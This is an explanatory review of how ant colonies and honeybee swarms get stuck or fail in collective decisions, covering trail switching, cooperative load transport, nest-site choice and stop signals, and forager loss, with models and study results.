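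Crowding probably had little effect here, since the researchers had cut the feeders into a star shape to reduce it. The ants did as well with feeders 52 centimetres apart as with feeders 10 centimetres apart, perhaps because some trails ran directly from one feeder to another. An ant that found weak syrup could follow such a trail to better food without returning to the nest first.

But the network was shrinking, and three hours may have been too short to show the effect of losing trails. A colony that had used one feeder for a whole day might have lost its trails to the other two and responded as slowly as a colony that had never known them.

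### When do ants give up an established trail?

A colony may also leave a working trail because its ants dislike the route. In *Effect of the land area elevation on the collective choice in ants*, Bles, Lozet and colleagues (2017) gave groups of 100 workers a forked path with one branch sloping up, the other sloping down, and the same syrup at both ends. When both feeders were open from the start, 13 of 14 *L. niger* groups and 15 of 18 groups of the red ant *Myrmica rubra* preferred the upper one.

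The researchers then ran trials in which only the lower feeder held syrup for the first 20 minutes. Nine groups of each species settled on it. After the upper feeder opened, eight of the nine *L. niger* groups and five of the nine *M. rubra* groups moved to it, or 72% overall. The *L. niger* result was surprising because that species is known for getting stuck on a trail. The exact percentage is uncertain because the methods section lists seven such trials per species, while the results section lists 11 and 10.

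Even with a trail leading to the lower feeder, 41% of *L. niger* ants that started down the slope turned back, compared with 3% of those going up. If half of the ants that turned back then tried the other branch, about a fifth of those starting downhill would end up going uphill. Under the choice formula for *L. niger*, that is enough to free a colony from a trail of 100 marks, even when both feeders are equally good. Nearly all of these mistakes in following the trail were in the useful direction, away from the lower feeder.

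It isn't clear that the upper feeder was better. Bles and colleagues expected ants to save energy by carrying their load downhill, but the ants walked at about the same speed on both slopes, and researchers have found that leafcutter ants use more energy walking on any slope than on flat ground. The ants may instead have preferred the upper feeder because aphids live on plants above the nest. Groups of 100 ants also lay weak trails. Bles and colleagues expect larger colonies to switch too, but did not test any.

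The strongest case of abandonment comes from wild ants given poisoned food. *Ants evade harmful food by active abandonment* (Zanola, Czaczkes and Josens, 2024) describes an experiment with Argentine ants on a university campus in Buenos Aires. The researchers attached two small bridges, at least seven metres apart, to a trunk trail, a busy path that ants use for months or years. Both bridges led to sugar solution. Once the ants were foraging on both, the researchers added 3% boric acid, a slow poison, to the solution on one bridge.

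The ants did not taste anything wrong. Nearly 98% of those that touched a drop of the poisoned solution drank it, about the same as for plain sugar. For two hours traffic on the poisoned bridge held up, and then it fell quickly:

| Hours after the poison was added | Fall in traffic on the poisoned bridge |
|---|---|
| 3 | 43% |
| 4 | 58% |
| 5 | 70% |
| 6 | 79% |
| 8 | 80% |

Traffic on the other bridge stayed high throughout, so the ants had not simply eaten enough. They had not died either, since only seven of 120 ants that drank the poison in a laboratory test were dead six hours later.

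A second experiment followed the ants for four days. Traffic on the poisoned bridge stayed 73 to 88% below its starting level, and the avoidance slowly spread along the trunk trail. Trunk traffic next to the bridge had fallen significantly by the second afternoon, about 26 hours after the poison appeared, and traffic four metres away on either side had fallen by the third afternoon, at about 50 hours. The largest drop on the trunk was 43%, and traffic did not drop at the plain-sugar bridge. In several trials, the ants made a detour that left the trunk trail before the poisoned bridge and rejoined it a couple of metres beyond.

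Boric acid kills over days, so deaths may have contributed to the later decline near the bridge, but they cannot explain the decline in the first six hours. A general loss of ants should have reduced traffic at the other bridge too.

Zanola and colleagues do not know how the ants abandoned the trail. Ants that felt ill may have learned to avoid the place where they last fed, and a signal such as a repellent mark or a change in the mix of pheromones probably spread the avoidance to nestmates. The ants left even though many of them had been reinforcing the trail and no better food had appeared.

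### Which conditions favour switching, and at what price?

Colonies switch most readily when something turns ants away from the old trail, such as a full feeder, a wall, an empty dish, a slope they dislike or a harmful meal. A better option elsewhere is a weaker trigger because most ants never encounter it. Switching is easier when the alternative is close, the colony already has a trail to it, or the old trail is weak.

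Each way out also has a price:

| What frees the colony | Cost in speed or accuracy |
|---|---|
| Crowding | Ants walk to the feeder and leave hungry before the colony responds |
| Random error | Some ants keep going to the worse feeder after the switch |
| Repellent marks | Ants may avoid a branch for over an hour, even if food appears there in the meantime |
| Exploration pheromone | Ants must cover the ground before there is any food to collect |
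| Trails to several feeders | Some ants keep visiting the weaker feeders |
| Turning back on a disliked route | Many trips down that route are wasted when it is the only one with food |
| Avoidance of harmful food | The colony takes in poison for about three hours before traffic falls |

Which of these drawbacks are worth accepting probably depends on what a species eats. Repellent marks suit Pharaoh's ant, a scavenger whose food often runs out.

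Colonies still have the most trouble switching feeders in the classic setup, where a plentiful but poor feeder comes first and a rich one appears later. None of these experiments tested wild colonies in this setup with feeders as far apart as natural food sources and a supply as limited as honeydew. Such a test would show how often lock-in harms ants outside the laboratory.

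## Why do ants carrying a load together get stuck?

In cooperative transport, several ants carry a large item together in one piece. Unlike foragers on a trail, which can split between two feeders, they must all go the same way. Each ant grips the item and pulls or pushes, and the item moves only if enough of them pull or push in the same direction. Carrying food home whole lets a colony get it away from aggressive competitors quickly (Czaczkes and Ratnieks, 2013, *Cooperative transport in ants*).

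Ants carrying a load together get stuck when their pulls cancel out. They can also get stuck when they all pull in the same direction and carry the load into a dead end. Preventing the first problem can make the second worse, because a team that agrees too firmly on a direction will keep pushing against a wall.

### How does a deadlock break?

In species that coordinate badly, ants may pull against each other for minutes or hours. McCreery, Correll and colleagues (2016), in *Consensus or Deadlock?*, used a model to find the simplest rule that would free such a team. Each of 20 simulated ants is pulling left, pulling right or not pulling. Idle ants join either side at a fixed rate. The researchers compared three rules for when an ant lets go:

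- She lets go at a constant rate, whatever the others do.
- She holds on longer when one side clearly outnumbers the other, even if she is on the losing side.
- She lets go sooner when she is outnumbered and holds on longer when she is with the majority.

Only the majority rule broke deadlocks. When ants had no preferred direction, teams using this rule converged on one side in all 1,000 simulations, while teams using the other rules never did. Under those rules, both sides lose ants at the same rate, so a small lead cannot grow. Knowing the way home helps only partly, because if 70% of joining ants choose the nest direction, 30% of the ants pulling at any time still pull the wrong way.

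Under the majority rule, an ant pulling left lets go at the rate

*G* = *b* / (1 + e^(*s*(*L* − *R*))),

where *L* and *R* are the numbers pulling left and right, *b* is the highest possible rate and *s* is the ants' sensitivity to the difference. Take *b* = 1 and *s* = 0.5. With ten ants pulling left and eight pulling right, those on the left let go at a rate of 0.27 and those on the right at 0.73. The lead therefore grows, and at 12 against six the rates are 0.05 and 0.95. This is symmetry breaking by positive feedback.

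Ants can start to break a deadlock only if they are sensitive enough. McCreery and colleagues derived a condition that amounts to *s* × *n* > 1, where *s* is the ants' sensitivity and *n* is the number of ants pulling on each side during the deadlock. In their main example, *n* is about 5.5 for a team of 20, so *s* must exceed 0.18. For a team of six, *n* is about 1.6, so *s* must exceed 0.61. Small teams are therefore more likely to stay stuck.

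The simulated ants need no signal to do this, unlike honeybee scouts, which use stop signals against rival nest sites. An ant could perhaps feel through the load which side is winning. This rule would work, but researchers had no direct way to measure whether real ants use it.

### Why do some species deadlock more than others?

McCreery (2017), in *A comparative approach to cooperative transport in ants*, measured persistence in four species. She pinned dead crickets to a board and recorded how long each ant pulled in one direction before stopping or changing course. In separate trials, she gave teams baits they could move and counted an attempt as a success if the bait travelled at least ten centimetres.

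| Species | Average pull in one direction | Share of time spent pulling | Successful attempts | Path length compared with a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Paratrechina longicornis* | 8.6 seconds | 36% | 38 of 39 | 1.2 times |
| *Formica podzolica* | 3.6 seconds | 14% | 45 of 47 | 2.1 times |
| *Formica obscuripes* | 4.6 seconds | 9% | 22 of 25 | 1.9 times |
| *Formica pallidefulva* | 2.4 seconds | 6% | 8 of 30 | 4.3 times |

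Of the four species, those that spent more time pulling succeeded more often, and those that held a direction longer took straighter paths. Both pairs of rankings match perfectly, but with only four species, two unrelated rankings have a one in 12 chance of being either identical or exactly reversed. The species also differ in many other ways, and all the *F. pallidefulva* data came from one colony.

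McCreery also tried to increase persistence directly by attaching a weighted string to baits that *F. podzolica* teams were already carrying. The string pulled continuously, about as hard as one worker. One such artificial worker made no detectable difference. Two seemed to straighten the path, but the result was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.074). A steady pull from a fixed point might also straighten a path mechanically, without changing the ants' behavior.

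Stubborn ants cooperate better, even though two stubborn sides might be expected to stay deadlocked for longer. If most ants know where the nest is, the larger side usually starts out pulling the right way, and persistence keeps that side from breaking up before the load moves. In the earlier model, persistence helped in this way when ants ignored the majority, but an intermediate level of persistence worked best when they followed it.

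Researchers have measured one difference between individual ants that carry well and those that carry poorly, which is persistence. Yielding to the majority could matter more, but tests with a pinned cricket could not show this because the cricket never moved, so the ants could not feel one side winning.

### What happens when a united team meets a wall?

*P. longicornis*, the longhorn crazy ant, rarely deadlocks for long. In *Effects of load mass and size on cooperative transport in ants*, McCreery, Bilek and colleagues (2019) gave teams of these ants 63 disks of different sizes and weights, the heaviest about 1,900 times the weight of a worker, and the teams moved all of them. They took 64 seconds on average to move a disk its first centimetre, but only 9.7 seconds to get moving again after hitting a wall. Agreeing on a direction probably explains only part of the slow start, because a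 heavy load also can't move until enough ants have taken hold.

A dead end is the greater danger for this species. In *Collective strategy for obstacle navigation during cooperative transport by ants*, McCreery, Dix and colleagues (2016) let teams carry a piece of tuna towards the nest, then put a Lego obstacle in the way. The obstacle was a straight wall in 22 trials and a cul-de-sac in 19. The cul-de-sac opened away from the nest, so the team had to go backwards to get out. In another 20 trials, the researchers closed the cul-de-sac with a door once the team was inside.

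Every team got past both obstacles, taking an average of one minute at the wall and six in the cul-de-sac. The teams could not have been using the simplest workable rule, which is to follow the obstacle's edge until the way to the nest is clear and then head for the nest. That rule works at a wall, but in a cul-de-sac the way looks clear as soon as the team has backed off a little, so a team following the rule would go straight back in.

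At first the teams moved left and right along the back wall of the cul-de-sac. The longer they stayed there, the further they moved away from the nest before turning back, until one of these trips took them out. Moving that far back from the start would have wasted time at the straight wall. The teams also often reversed direction for no visible reason, which sometimes made them miss an exit they had nearly reached but could also keep them from following a very long wall the wrong way.

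These teams were stuck in the cul-de-sac but not deadlocked, since they stood still less than 2% of the time, about the same as on open ground. In the sealed trap they stalled 24% of the time, ants let go of the food, and the backward runs got shorter. The slowdown began before teams in the open cul-de-sac would normally have escaped. The door also shut other ants out, and losing contact with them may have changed the team's behaviour.

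### How many obstacles can a team handle?

Gelblum, Fonio and colleagues (2020), in *Ant collective cognition allows for efficient navigation through disordered environments*, tested the same species in an arena 70 centimetres long, with small cubes scattered at random across it. The ants carried a silicone ring, two centimetres across, towards the nest. Single ants could slip between neighbouring cubes but the ring could not, so an ant might know a way home that was too narrow for her load.

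The researchers measured density by coverage, the share of the arena that the centre of the ring could not reach. The ants were less likely to succeed as coverage rose, and they solved mazes only up to 55%, or 300 cubes. At about 60%, known as the percolation threshold, the cubes begin to form barriers right across the arena, and most mazes have no solution. The ants came close to the limit of what any carrier could do.

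Some teams that failed below that limit may still have been able to escape. A trial counted as a failure if the ring had not arrived within eight minutes, and some teams in the Lego cul-de-sac needed longer than that to escape. Teams that were badly stuck sometimes climbed over the cubes with the ring, which also counted as a failure.

Gelblum and colleagues compared the ants with a "pinball" model, in which a ring drifts towards the nest, rolls around the cubes it hits and gets small random pushes. They adjusted the model to match the ants' movement in an empty arena. Among scattered cubes, the ring did as well as the ants. Where cubes formed larger traps, the ants did better, except in the densest mazes, where both failed. The ants escaped from 19 of the 28 deepest traps they entered, while the simulated ring escaped from about one in seven. Neither stronger random pushes nor a rule that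 made the ring move differently when stuck let it match the ants.

An extended model performed almost as well as the ants when it included information from further away. In this model, a stuck ring headed for a point within ten centimetres that would help it get round the obstacle. Increasing the range beyond ten centimetres brought no further benefit.

A short range is enough because large traps are rare. As long as a random maze is comfortably solvable, the chance of meeting an obstacle falls exponentially with its size. The size of the largest obstacle on a journey of length *d* therefore grows only in proportion to log *d*, and so does the range needed to get round it. In mazes with less than 55% coverage, about 94% of traps were smaller than the ants' ten-centimetre range.

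### How does the team find out about a way round?

When a load gets stuck, ants that are not carrying anything spread out to about ten centimetres around it, and some return and take hold. A newly attached ant can steer the whole team for up to ten centimetres. Because different ants arrive by different routes, the team tries one possible way out after another. When researchers stopped ants from entering a trap by these routes, the team inside explored much less of it.

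New arrivals do not explain every escape. In the Lego cul-de-sac, a new ant joined at the decisive turn in six of 19 trials, and in 11 the researchers could see no cause. A team member may have turned at random, or picked up information from an ant that touched her without gripping the food.

Ants carrying a load together have to balance conforming to the team against responding to new information. When they conform too little, their pulls cancel out and the load stops, but when they conform too much, one ant that knows the way cannot turn the team out of a dead end.

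The majority rule would make that second problem severe. With the same values of *b* and *s* as before, a newcomer pulling against 19 ants lets go about 8,000 times as readily as each of them does. Such a team would never deadlock for long, but no newcomer could steer it. Since newcomers do steer teams of real crazy ants, the ants must be doing something missing from the model.

Groups might avoid getting stuck if a few ants that hold their direction lead many that give way easily. McCreery found that crazy ants had the highest average persistence of her four species and apparently the widest variation, with one ant pulling the same way for more than 90 seconds. It would help if the persistent ants were also the well-informed ones, but she did not test this.

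Ants that are not carrying the load can also clear some obstacles from its path. *Ants engaged in cooperative food transport show anticipatory and nest-oriented clearing* describes crazy ants removing gravel-sized beads from around a load, especially the beads most likely to get in its way. Fresh pheromone marks from recruiting ants trigger this clearing, which significantly shortened the journey.

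### Do people carrying a load do any better?

People are one of the few other animals that carry large loads together, so researchers can give both species the same problem. Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues built a puzzle in different sizes for longhorn crazy ants and for people (*Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*, 2025). According to Nautilus' *The collective power of ants*, the solvers had to move a T-shaped load through three chambers joined by two narrow slits. Ants worked alone, in teams of about seven or in larger teams. People worked alone or in groups of up to 26, pulling on handles fitted with force meters. Some of the human groups could communicate freely, while others could communicate only in limited ways, much as ants do.

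Ant teams did much better than single ants, while people with limited communication did worse in groups than alone. The slowest of these human groups did worse than the best ant teams, according to the researchers' summary on the Weizmann Institute's page *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans*. Groups of people who could communicate freely did about as well as their average member, but not as well as their best. A single person still found the puzzle easier than a large team of ants did.

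The researchers attribute the ants' gain to a short-term memory that exists only in the team. A moving team tends to keep its direction, so it is less likely to repeat a mistake. They found that people preferred the group's consensus to their own considered view, so the group tried the most obvious moves first.

The human groups therefore had the same problem as the crazy ants, rather than that of *F. pallidefulva*, because they agreed on the wrong move. How much this hinders a group must depend on the puzzle. The obvious moves were mistakes here, but in a puzzle where they were correct, the same readiness to agree would probably have saved time.

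## Why do some honeybee swarms fail to agree on a home?

A honeybee swarm, like a team of ants carrying a load, must agree on one direction to move together. If its scouts back different sites, the swarm may stay on its branch undecided, or take off and split in the air. McCreery and colleagues attribute both outcomes to deadlock.

### How does a swarm normally move?

In spring the old queen and about half the workers leave a crowded hive and cluster nearby, usually on a branch. Several hundred scouts then look for cavities. As Makinson and Beekman explain in *Moving without a purpose*, a scout that finds a suitable cavity dances for it, then keeps flying back to inspect it, dancing less after each trip until she stops. Scouts dance longer at first for better sites, so support for those sites lasts longer and draws more recruits.

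Scouts also respond to the number of other scouts at a site. For *Choosing a home*, Seeley and Visscher (2003) watched four swarms on a nearly treeless island in Maine, where two nest boxes were almost the only sites available. Preparations for flight began once at least 10 to 15 bees were at one of the boxes. Scouts then made a piping sound on the cluster, which prompts the other bees to warm their flight muscles to about 35°C. Take-off usually follows about an hour later.

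Only about 5% of the bees have visited the new site by then, according to Beekman and colleagues (2006). In a swarm of 7,500, that would leave about 375 bees to guide the rest. They lead by streaking through the airborne swarm toward the new home.

### How often does it go wrong?

The German zoologist Martin Lindauer studied 19 swarms in the classic observations he published in 1955. According to Seeley and Visscher's account of his work, two of them, which he called Balcony and Moosach, took off while their dancers were still advertising two different sites. Both divided in the air, stalled and settled again. The Balcony swarm lost its queen when it split, and without a queen a swarm cannot found a colony. The Moosach swarm then reached agreement and moved successfully, although people often say that both swarms failed.

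Two of the 19 swarms took off without agreement, but only one of those two failed permanently. With so few swarms, the true rate of split take-offs could be anywhere from about 1% to 33%.

Seeley and Visscher saw a third case themselves. On the second day of one trial, their swarm had at least 10 to 20 scouts at each of the two boxes. They wondered whether a swarm this divided could move, so they released the queen from her cage. The bees took off at 12:04 and formed an unusually large cloud on both sides of a building. Most of them moved about 40 metres towards one box and stopped. By 12:15 about half the swarm was back where it had started, with the queen nearby. Only about ten bees reached the box the swarm had headed towards, and none reached the other.

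The scouts resumed dancing, and this time one box had a clear lead in both the number of dances for it and the number of scouts at it. The swarm took off again at 13:13 and moved in.

The failed flight is surprising because the dancers already strongly favoured one box. In the last 20 minutes before take-off, they made 2,824 waggle runs for it and 360 for the other. Two other swarms in the study also took off before their dancers were unanimous, but they set off towards the right box. The building may have helped to divide the swarm, but the number of scouts still visiting the second box probably mattered more.

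### What happens when two sites have equal support?

Scouts gradually stop dancing for every site, but they stop sooner for a worse one, which normally settles the choice. If two sites are equally good, both lose supporters at the same rate, so this process favors neither.

Recruitment doesn't solve the problem either, because bees respond to dances in proportion to the amount of dancing for each site. This protects a foraging colony from lock-in, but it also keeps a small lead from growing by itself, so house-hunting scouts can remain evenly divided.

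Bees break the tie with the stop signal, which also cuts short dances for dangerous feeding places. To give it, a scout butts her head against a dancer and vibrates for about a fifth of a second. In *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms* (2012), Seeley, Visscher and colleagues offered each of two swarms a pair of identical boxes and marked the scouts at one box pink and those at the other yellow. While the swarms were choosing, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts of the other box and only 24 from scouts of their own. When they gave each of two other swarms a single box, 26% of dancers received stop signals, compared with 66% when there were two boxes.

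Dancers seldom stopped at the first signal, but on average they stopped about 36 seconds later. Even in long dances, most signals came near the end, which suggests that they caused the bees to stop. If signals simply became more likely as a dance went on, long dances should have had many by the middle. The researchers did not test this more directly by delivering signals themselves.

Seeley and colleagues then compared three models of a choice between equal sites. In the first, scouts convert their rivals directly to their own site. In the second, scouts give stop signals to every dancer they meet. These two models end in a stable tie. In the third, scouts stop only dancers for the rival site, and a tie breaks if they do this often enough.

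The effect of stop signals depends on which scouts they silence. If 30 scouts support site A and 20 support site B, silencing ten of A's supporters produces a tie, while silencing ten of B's widens A's lead to 30 against 10.

- **Signals to every dancer.** The groups lose scouts in proportion to their size, six from A and four from B. If the ten free scouts then follow dances in proportion, six go back to A and four to B, so the score is still 30 to 20.
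- **Signals to rivals only.** Thirty scouts looking for 20 rivals meet them as often as 20 looking for 30, so each group loses five. That leaves 25 to 15. The ten free scouts now divide about six to four, and A ends up ahead by about 31 to 19.

### How much stop-signalling does it take?

Pais, Hogan and colleagues (2013), in *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making*, analysed the third model in more detail. Let *A* and *B* be the shares of scouts committed to each site, *U* the share committed to neither, *v* the value of each site and *σ* the rate of stop-signalling. For two equal sites,

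d*A*/d*t* = *vU* + *vUA* − *A*/*v* − *σAB*.

The four terms are scouts finding the site for themselves, scouts recruited by dances, scouts giving up, and scouts silenced by the other side. The equation for *B* is the same with *A* and *B* swapped. Subtracting one from the other gives the change in A's lead:

d(*A* − *B*)/d*t* = (*vU* − 1/*v*)(*A* − *B*).

The stop signals have dropped out, since they cost both sides the same number of scouts. They matter because they increase *U*, the pool of scouts that dancers can recruit. A lead grows only while *U* is greater than 1/*v*². To keep the pool that large during a tie, the rate of stop-signalling has to exceed

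*σ** = 4*v*³/(*v*² − 1)².

| Value of both sites (*v*) | Share of scouts that must be uncommitted | Stop-signalling rate needed (*σ**) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 44% | 8.6 |
| 2 | 25% | 3.6 |
| 3 | 11% | 1.7 |
| 5 | 4% | 0.9 |

At *v* = 2 without any stop signals, the tie settles with only about 8% of scouts uncommitted, far short of the 25% needed to break it. The table's units are arbitrary, so they can't be converted to signals per minute in a real swarm, but the table does show that a tie between good sites is much easier to break than one between poor sites. *Multi-agent decision-making dynamics inspired by honeybees* (Gray, Franci and colleagues, 2017) describes the threshold as inversely proportional to the value of the sites, which is close to what the formula gives when *v* is large.

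Pais and colleagues found that when one site is slightly better than another, a high rate of stop-signalling can lead the swarm to settle on the worse one. Strong positive feedback creates the same risk for ants on a trail.

The number of sites also matters. Reina, Marshall and colleagues (2016), in *Model of the best-of-N nest-site selection process in honeybees*, showed that with Pais's settings a model swarm could not break a tie among three or more equally good sites. It could break the tie if scouts signalled more relative to how often they found or abandoned sites on their own, but the relative amount of signalling needed to rule out deadlock grew roughly with the square of the number of sites. A swarm might therefore find it harder to agree in a wood full of similar hollow trees than on a bare island with two nest boxes.

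Real bees may do better than this model because a dancer tolerates several stop signals before she stops dancing. *Non-linear inhibitory responses enhance performance in collective decision-making* (2024) added a minimum number of stop signals to a related model and found that it helped groups agree, especially when the options were similar. Stop signals also helped robots in *Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases* (2025). Swarms that used them usually decided faster and stayed together better than swarms whose members converted one another directly. Direct conversion led to weak majorities or deadlock more often as the number of options increased.

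### Why can two sites reach a quorum at once?

A scout can detect a quorum only at the site she is visiting, perhaps by seeing the other scouts or bumping into them, and she can't tell from there whether a rival site has one too. This usually doesn't matter, because by the time one site has a quorum, dancing and stop signals have already reduced support for the others. But a swarm has several hundred scouts and a quorum needs only 10 to 20 at a time, so two sites can each have a quorum when the swarm hasn't agreed on either.

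Once piping begins, scouts direct stop signals at dancers for their own site as well as those for the rival site. In the two-box trials, dancers then received 185 stop signals from scouts of the other box and 210 from scouts of their own. Stopping dances for both sites probably helps keep scouts on the cluster, ready to guide the flight. But if two sites already have a quorum, it may keep guides for both sites on the cluster.

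To find out which scouts lead, Makinson and Beekman forced eight swarms into the air before they were ready to fly, by gently scraping bees off the board where they had clustered. Scouts in each swarm had already been dancing for at least two of four nest boxes. None of the eight swarms reached a box. Three drifted five to ten metres and settled in the grass, and the others went back to the board. The researchers also scraped off two swarms after piping had peaked, and both flew to a box.

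One of the eight swarms failed even though its scouts were dancing vigorously for a single site. Makinson and Beekman concluded that a scout guides the swarm only if she has met a quorum at her site. If so, dissenters without a quorum don't try to lead, but two quorums produce two teams of guides. This would explain why some swarms fly straight with a few dissenters still dancing, whereas the Maine swarm split despite its eight-to-one majority.

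The evidence for this is suggestive but incomplete. Piping also warms the bees up, so the eight swarms may have been unready in some other way. Makinson and Beekman doubt that cold was the problem, because cold bees would have dropped to the ground and, they say, the air was often well over 30°C. But the temperatures they recorded at take-off ranged from 19 to 35°C, and were above 30°C for only one of the eight swarms. They also did not record which sites the piping scouts had visited. A firmer test would be to identify those scouts and track them in flight.

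Disagreement during flight is less of a problem for the red dwarf honeybee, *Apis florea*, because it nests in the open and doesn't need to land in an exact spot. Its swarms often take off while scouts are still dancing for several places, and seem to fly in the average direction. A swarm that needs a particular tree hole would miss both sites if it flew halfway between them.

### Why is losing the queen so serious?

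Workers will not complete a move without their queen. In most of their trials, Seeley and Visscher kept her caged at the starting point. The swarm took off, headed for its new home, and then came back to cluster around her. If a flying swarm splits, at least one part is without the queen and has to return or find her.

Swarming bees can search for a lost queen. *Queen Finding by Swarming Honey Bees* (Boch, Mautz and Morse, 1972) describes a few workers flying back and forth between the cluster and the queen. They perform buzzing runs at both places, which stir the clustered bees into flight, and workers release a scent, mostly near the queen. This can reunite a swarm only if a worker finds the queen while she is still alive.

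### What if the swarm finds no good site?

Each bee leaves the hive with 30 to 40 milligrams of sugar solution, so a swarm of 7,500 carries 225 to 300 grams. The swarm does not forage again until it has a home, so it can starve if it takes too long to choose one. Cold, wet weather makes starvation more likely. On its first day, the Maine swarm that later split had 40 to 50 scouts at one box, and every dance was for that box, but the piping stopped when storm clouds gathered.

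If all the known sites are poor, waiting makes sense at first. In the model, a tie between two poor sites leaves some scouts uncommitted and free to search. When Pais and colleagues simulated such a tie and then added a better third site, the swarm chose it. But if no better site turns up, the swarm can keep waiting until it has too little food left to found a colony.

Pais and colleagues suggest that scouts could give more stop signals as time passes, until even a tie between poor sites breaks. This is a prediction from the model, and they offer no observations of swarms doing it. More stop signals wouldn't help a swarm with only one poor site, because there are no rivals to stop. They also couldn't break a tie if *v* is below 1, because the equation for the lead would require *U* to be more than 100%. Such a swarm would have to find a better site or lower its standards.

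This is the least well documented of the three failures. The Balcony, Moosach and Maine swarms all had sites that their scouts were willing to support.

### Why can rock ants repair a split?

The rock ant *Temnothorax albipennis* also uses a quorum to choose a nest. A scout first leads nestmates to a promising site one at a time. Once she finds about 9 to 17 ants there, she switches to carrying nestmates, which is faster. Researchers have confirmed the role of the quorum by changing the number of ants in a nest. As of 2003, Seeley and Visscher had not yet done this kind of experiment with bees.

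These ant colonies also split. In the radio-tag experiment, most did so when the two nests were close together. A split colony can often reunite later, because ants can keep carrying nestmates from one nest to the other.

A rock ant colony usually has only one queen too, so having a single queen doesn't explain the difference. But the ant queen is in a nest that the scouts can find again, and a worker can carry her, whereas a honeybee queen may land anywhere and her workers can't carry her.

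Rock ants also move piecemeal. If an ant is carried to the wrong nest, correcting the mistake takes one short trip, whereas a honeybee swarm puts thousands of bees into the air together. Both parts of a split ant colony also have shelter while they resolve the split, but a swarm on a branch is in the open and using up its food.

Two of the three split swarms recovered by returning to their cluster and choosing again. This works well as long as the queen returns too.

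### Should a swarm wait until every scout agrees?

If swarms waited until all the dancing scouts favored the same site, they would probably avoid most split take-offs, but a single scout that kept dancing for a bad site could hold up thousands of bees. Seeley and Visscher add that scouts would have to keep checking dances all over the cluster, and that this would get harder as the swarm got larger. Counting the bees at one site need not get harder in a larger swarm.

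A larger quorum would take longer to reach, but that should give the leading site more time to draw scouts away from its rivals, and more scouts would have checked the site and learned the way there. Seeley and Visscher suggest that natural selection has set the quorum at a good balance between accuracy and speed. This is plausible, but their study of four swarms can't establish whether a quorum of 30 would have served the swarms better or worse.

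Taking off without agreement destroyed one in 19 of Lindauer's swarms, which gives a rough estimate of the risk. If that rate is typical, waiting for unanimity would improve survival only if the delay killed fewer than one swarm in 19 that would otherwise have survived. Most of the harm comes from losing queens, because a failed take-off that spares the queen may do little damage. The Maine swarm set off again 69 minutes after its first attempt. To compare the two risks properly, researchers would need to know how many swarms die because they take too long to choose.

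## How can the loss of foragers bring down a honeybee colony?

A honeybee colony has to replace its foragers constantly, because a forager lives for only about a week after she starts collecting food. Bees that work inside the hive are much safer. When foragers die, younger bees take their place, which normally keeps the colony going. But if foragers keep dying too fast, too few bees stay in the hive to raise the next generation, and the colony can shrink until it fails.

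### What keeps young bees at home?

A worker usually spends her first two or three weeks as an adult inside the hive, feeding larvae and doing other chores, before she begins to forage. Khoury, Myerscough and Barron (2011) explain in *A Quantitative Model of Honey Bee Colony Population Dynamics* that old foragers delay this change by passing a chemical called ethyl oleate to young bees when they share food.

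When foragers are scarce, less of the chemical circulates and hive bees start foraging younger than usual, which biologists call precocious foraging. When there are too many foragers, some go back to nursing. Researchers have assembled colonies with no foragers and others with only foragers, and both soon moved back towards the usual mix.

This is negative feedback on the share of bees that forage, and it copes well with a brief loss. If the losses continue, it becomes part of a positive feedback on the size of the colony:

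1. Foragers die faster than usual, so hive bees start foraging younger.
2. The young foragers bring back less food and die sooner than experienced ones.
3. Fewer bees stay in the hive to rear brood (the eggs, larvae and pupae), so fewer new adults emerge.
4. The colony is again short of foragers, and even younger bees go out.

### How many deaths can a colony stand?

Khoury and colleagues modelled a colony as *H* hive bees and *F* foragers, with *N* = *H* + *F* adults in all:

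d*H*/d*t* = *LN*/(*w* + *N*) − *H*(*α* − *σF*/*N*)

d*F*/d*t* = *H*(*α* − *σF*/*N*) − *mF*

The first term is the number of new adults each day. The queen lays *L* eggs a day, and a larger colony raises more of them, reaching half when *N* = *w*. The term in both equations is the number of hive bees that become foragers each day. They do so at a rate *α* when there are no foragers, and more slowly as the foragers' share of the colony rises, with *σ* setting the strength of this effect. Foragers die at a rate *m*, and hive bees don't die.

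The researchers set *L* = 2,000, *w* = 27,000, *α* = 0.25 and *σ* = 0.75. With these values, bees in a colony with no foragers wait four days on average before they start foraging. Once a third of the bees are foragers, no more bees start.

In a steady colony, births balance deaths. If the average adult lives *T* days, *LN*/(*w* + *N*) must equal *N*/*T*, which gives

*N* = *LT* − *w*.

With these values, the colony can survive only if its adults live for more than *w*/*L* = 13.5 days on average.

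At *m* = 0.24, foragers make up 23.5% of the colony. Hive bees therefore start foraging at a rate of 0.25 − 0.75 × 0.235 = 0.074 a day, or after 13.6 days on average, and then live another 4.2 days. The table gives the same calculation for other death rates, starting with one typical of healthy colonies.

| Forager death rate a day (*m*) | Average age at first foraging | Average days as a forager | Average adult life | Final size of colony |
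|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.154 | 18.4 days | 6.5 | 24.9 days | 22,800 |
| 0.24 | 13.6 days | 4.2 | 17.7 days | 8,460 |
| 0.30 | 11.8 days | 3.3 | 15.1 days | 3,260 |
| 0.355 | 10.7 days | 2.8 | 13.5 days | About 0 |
| 0.40 | 10.0 days | 2.5 | 12.5 days | 0 |

The threshold is about *m* = 0.355. Khoury and colleagues say this cuts forager survival by roughly two-thirds, but a fall from 6.5 days to 2.8 is a 57% reduction.

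The average bee lives 12.4 fewer days in the last row than in the first. Four of those days are lost because foragers die sooner. The other 8.4 are lost because bees start foraging at a younger age, which is how the model colony responds to losing foragers.

### Would the colony do better if young bees stayed at home?

If bees always started foraging at 18.4 days old, however many foragers had died, the average adult would live for 20.9 days at *m* = 0.40. The formula then gives a stable colony of about 14,800 bees instead of a collapse. Khoury and colleagues likewise concluded that a high forager death rate would not destroy the colony if it had no social consequences.

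This model ignores food, so it does not show that young bees should stay at home. Khoury, Barron and Myerscough (2013) added food in *Modelling Food and Population Dynamics in Honey Bee Colonies*. They estimate that a forager collects about 0.1 grams a day when food is plentiful, an adult eats 0.007 grams a day, and each egg or larva needs 0.018 grams a day for nine days.

If the colony kept its young bees at home, only 12% of the adults would be foragers. They would bring in about 12 grams of food a day for every 1,000 adults, but the colony would eat about 15, so it would slowly run out. When young bees start foraging early, 20% of the adults forage and bring in about 20 grams a day per 1,000 adults, roughly what such a colony eats.

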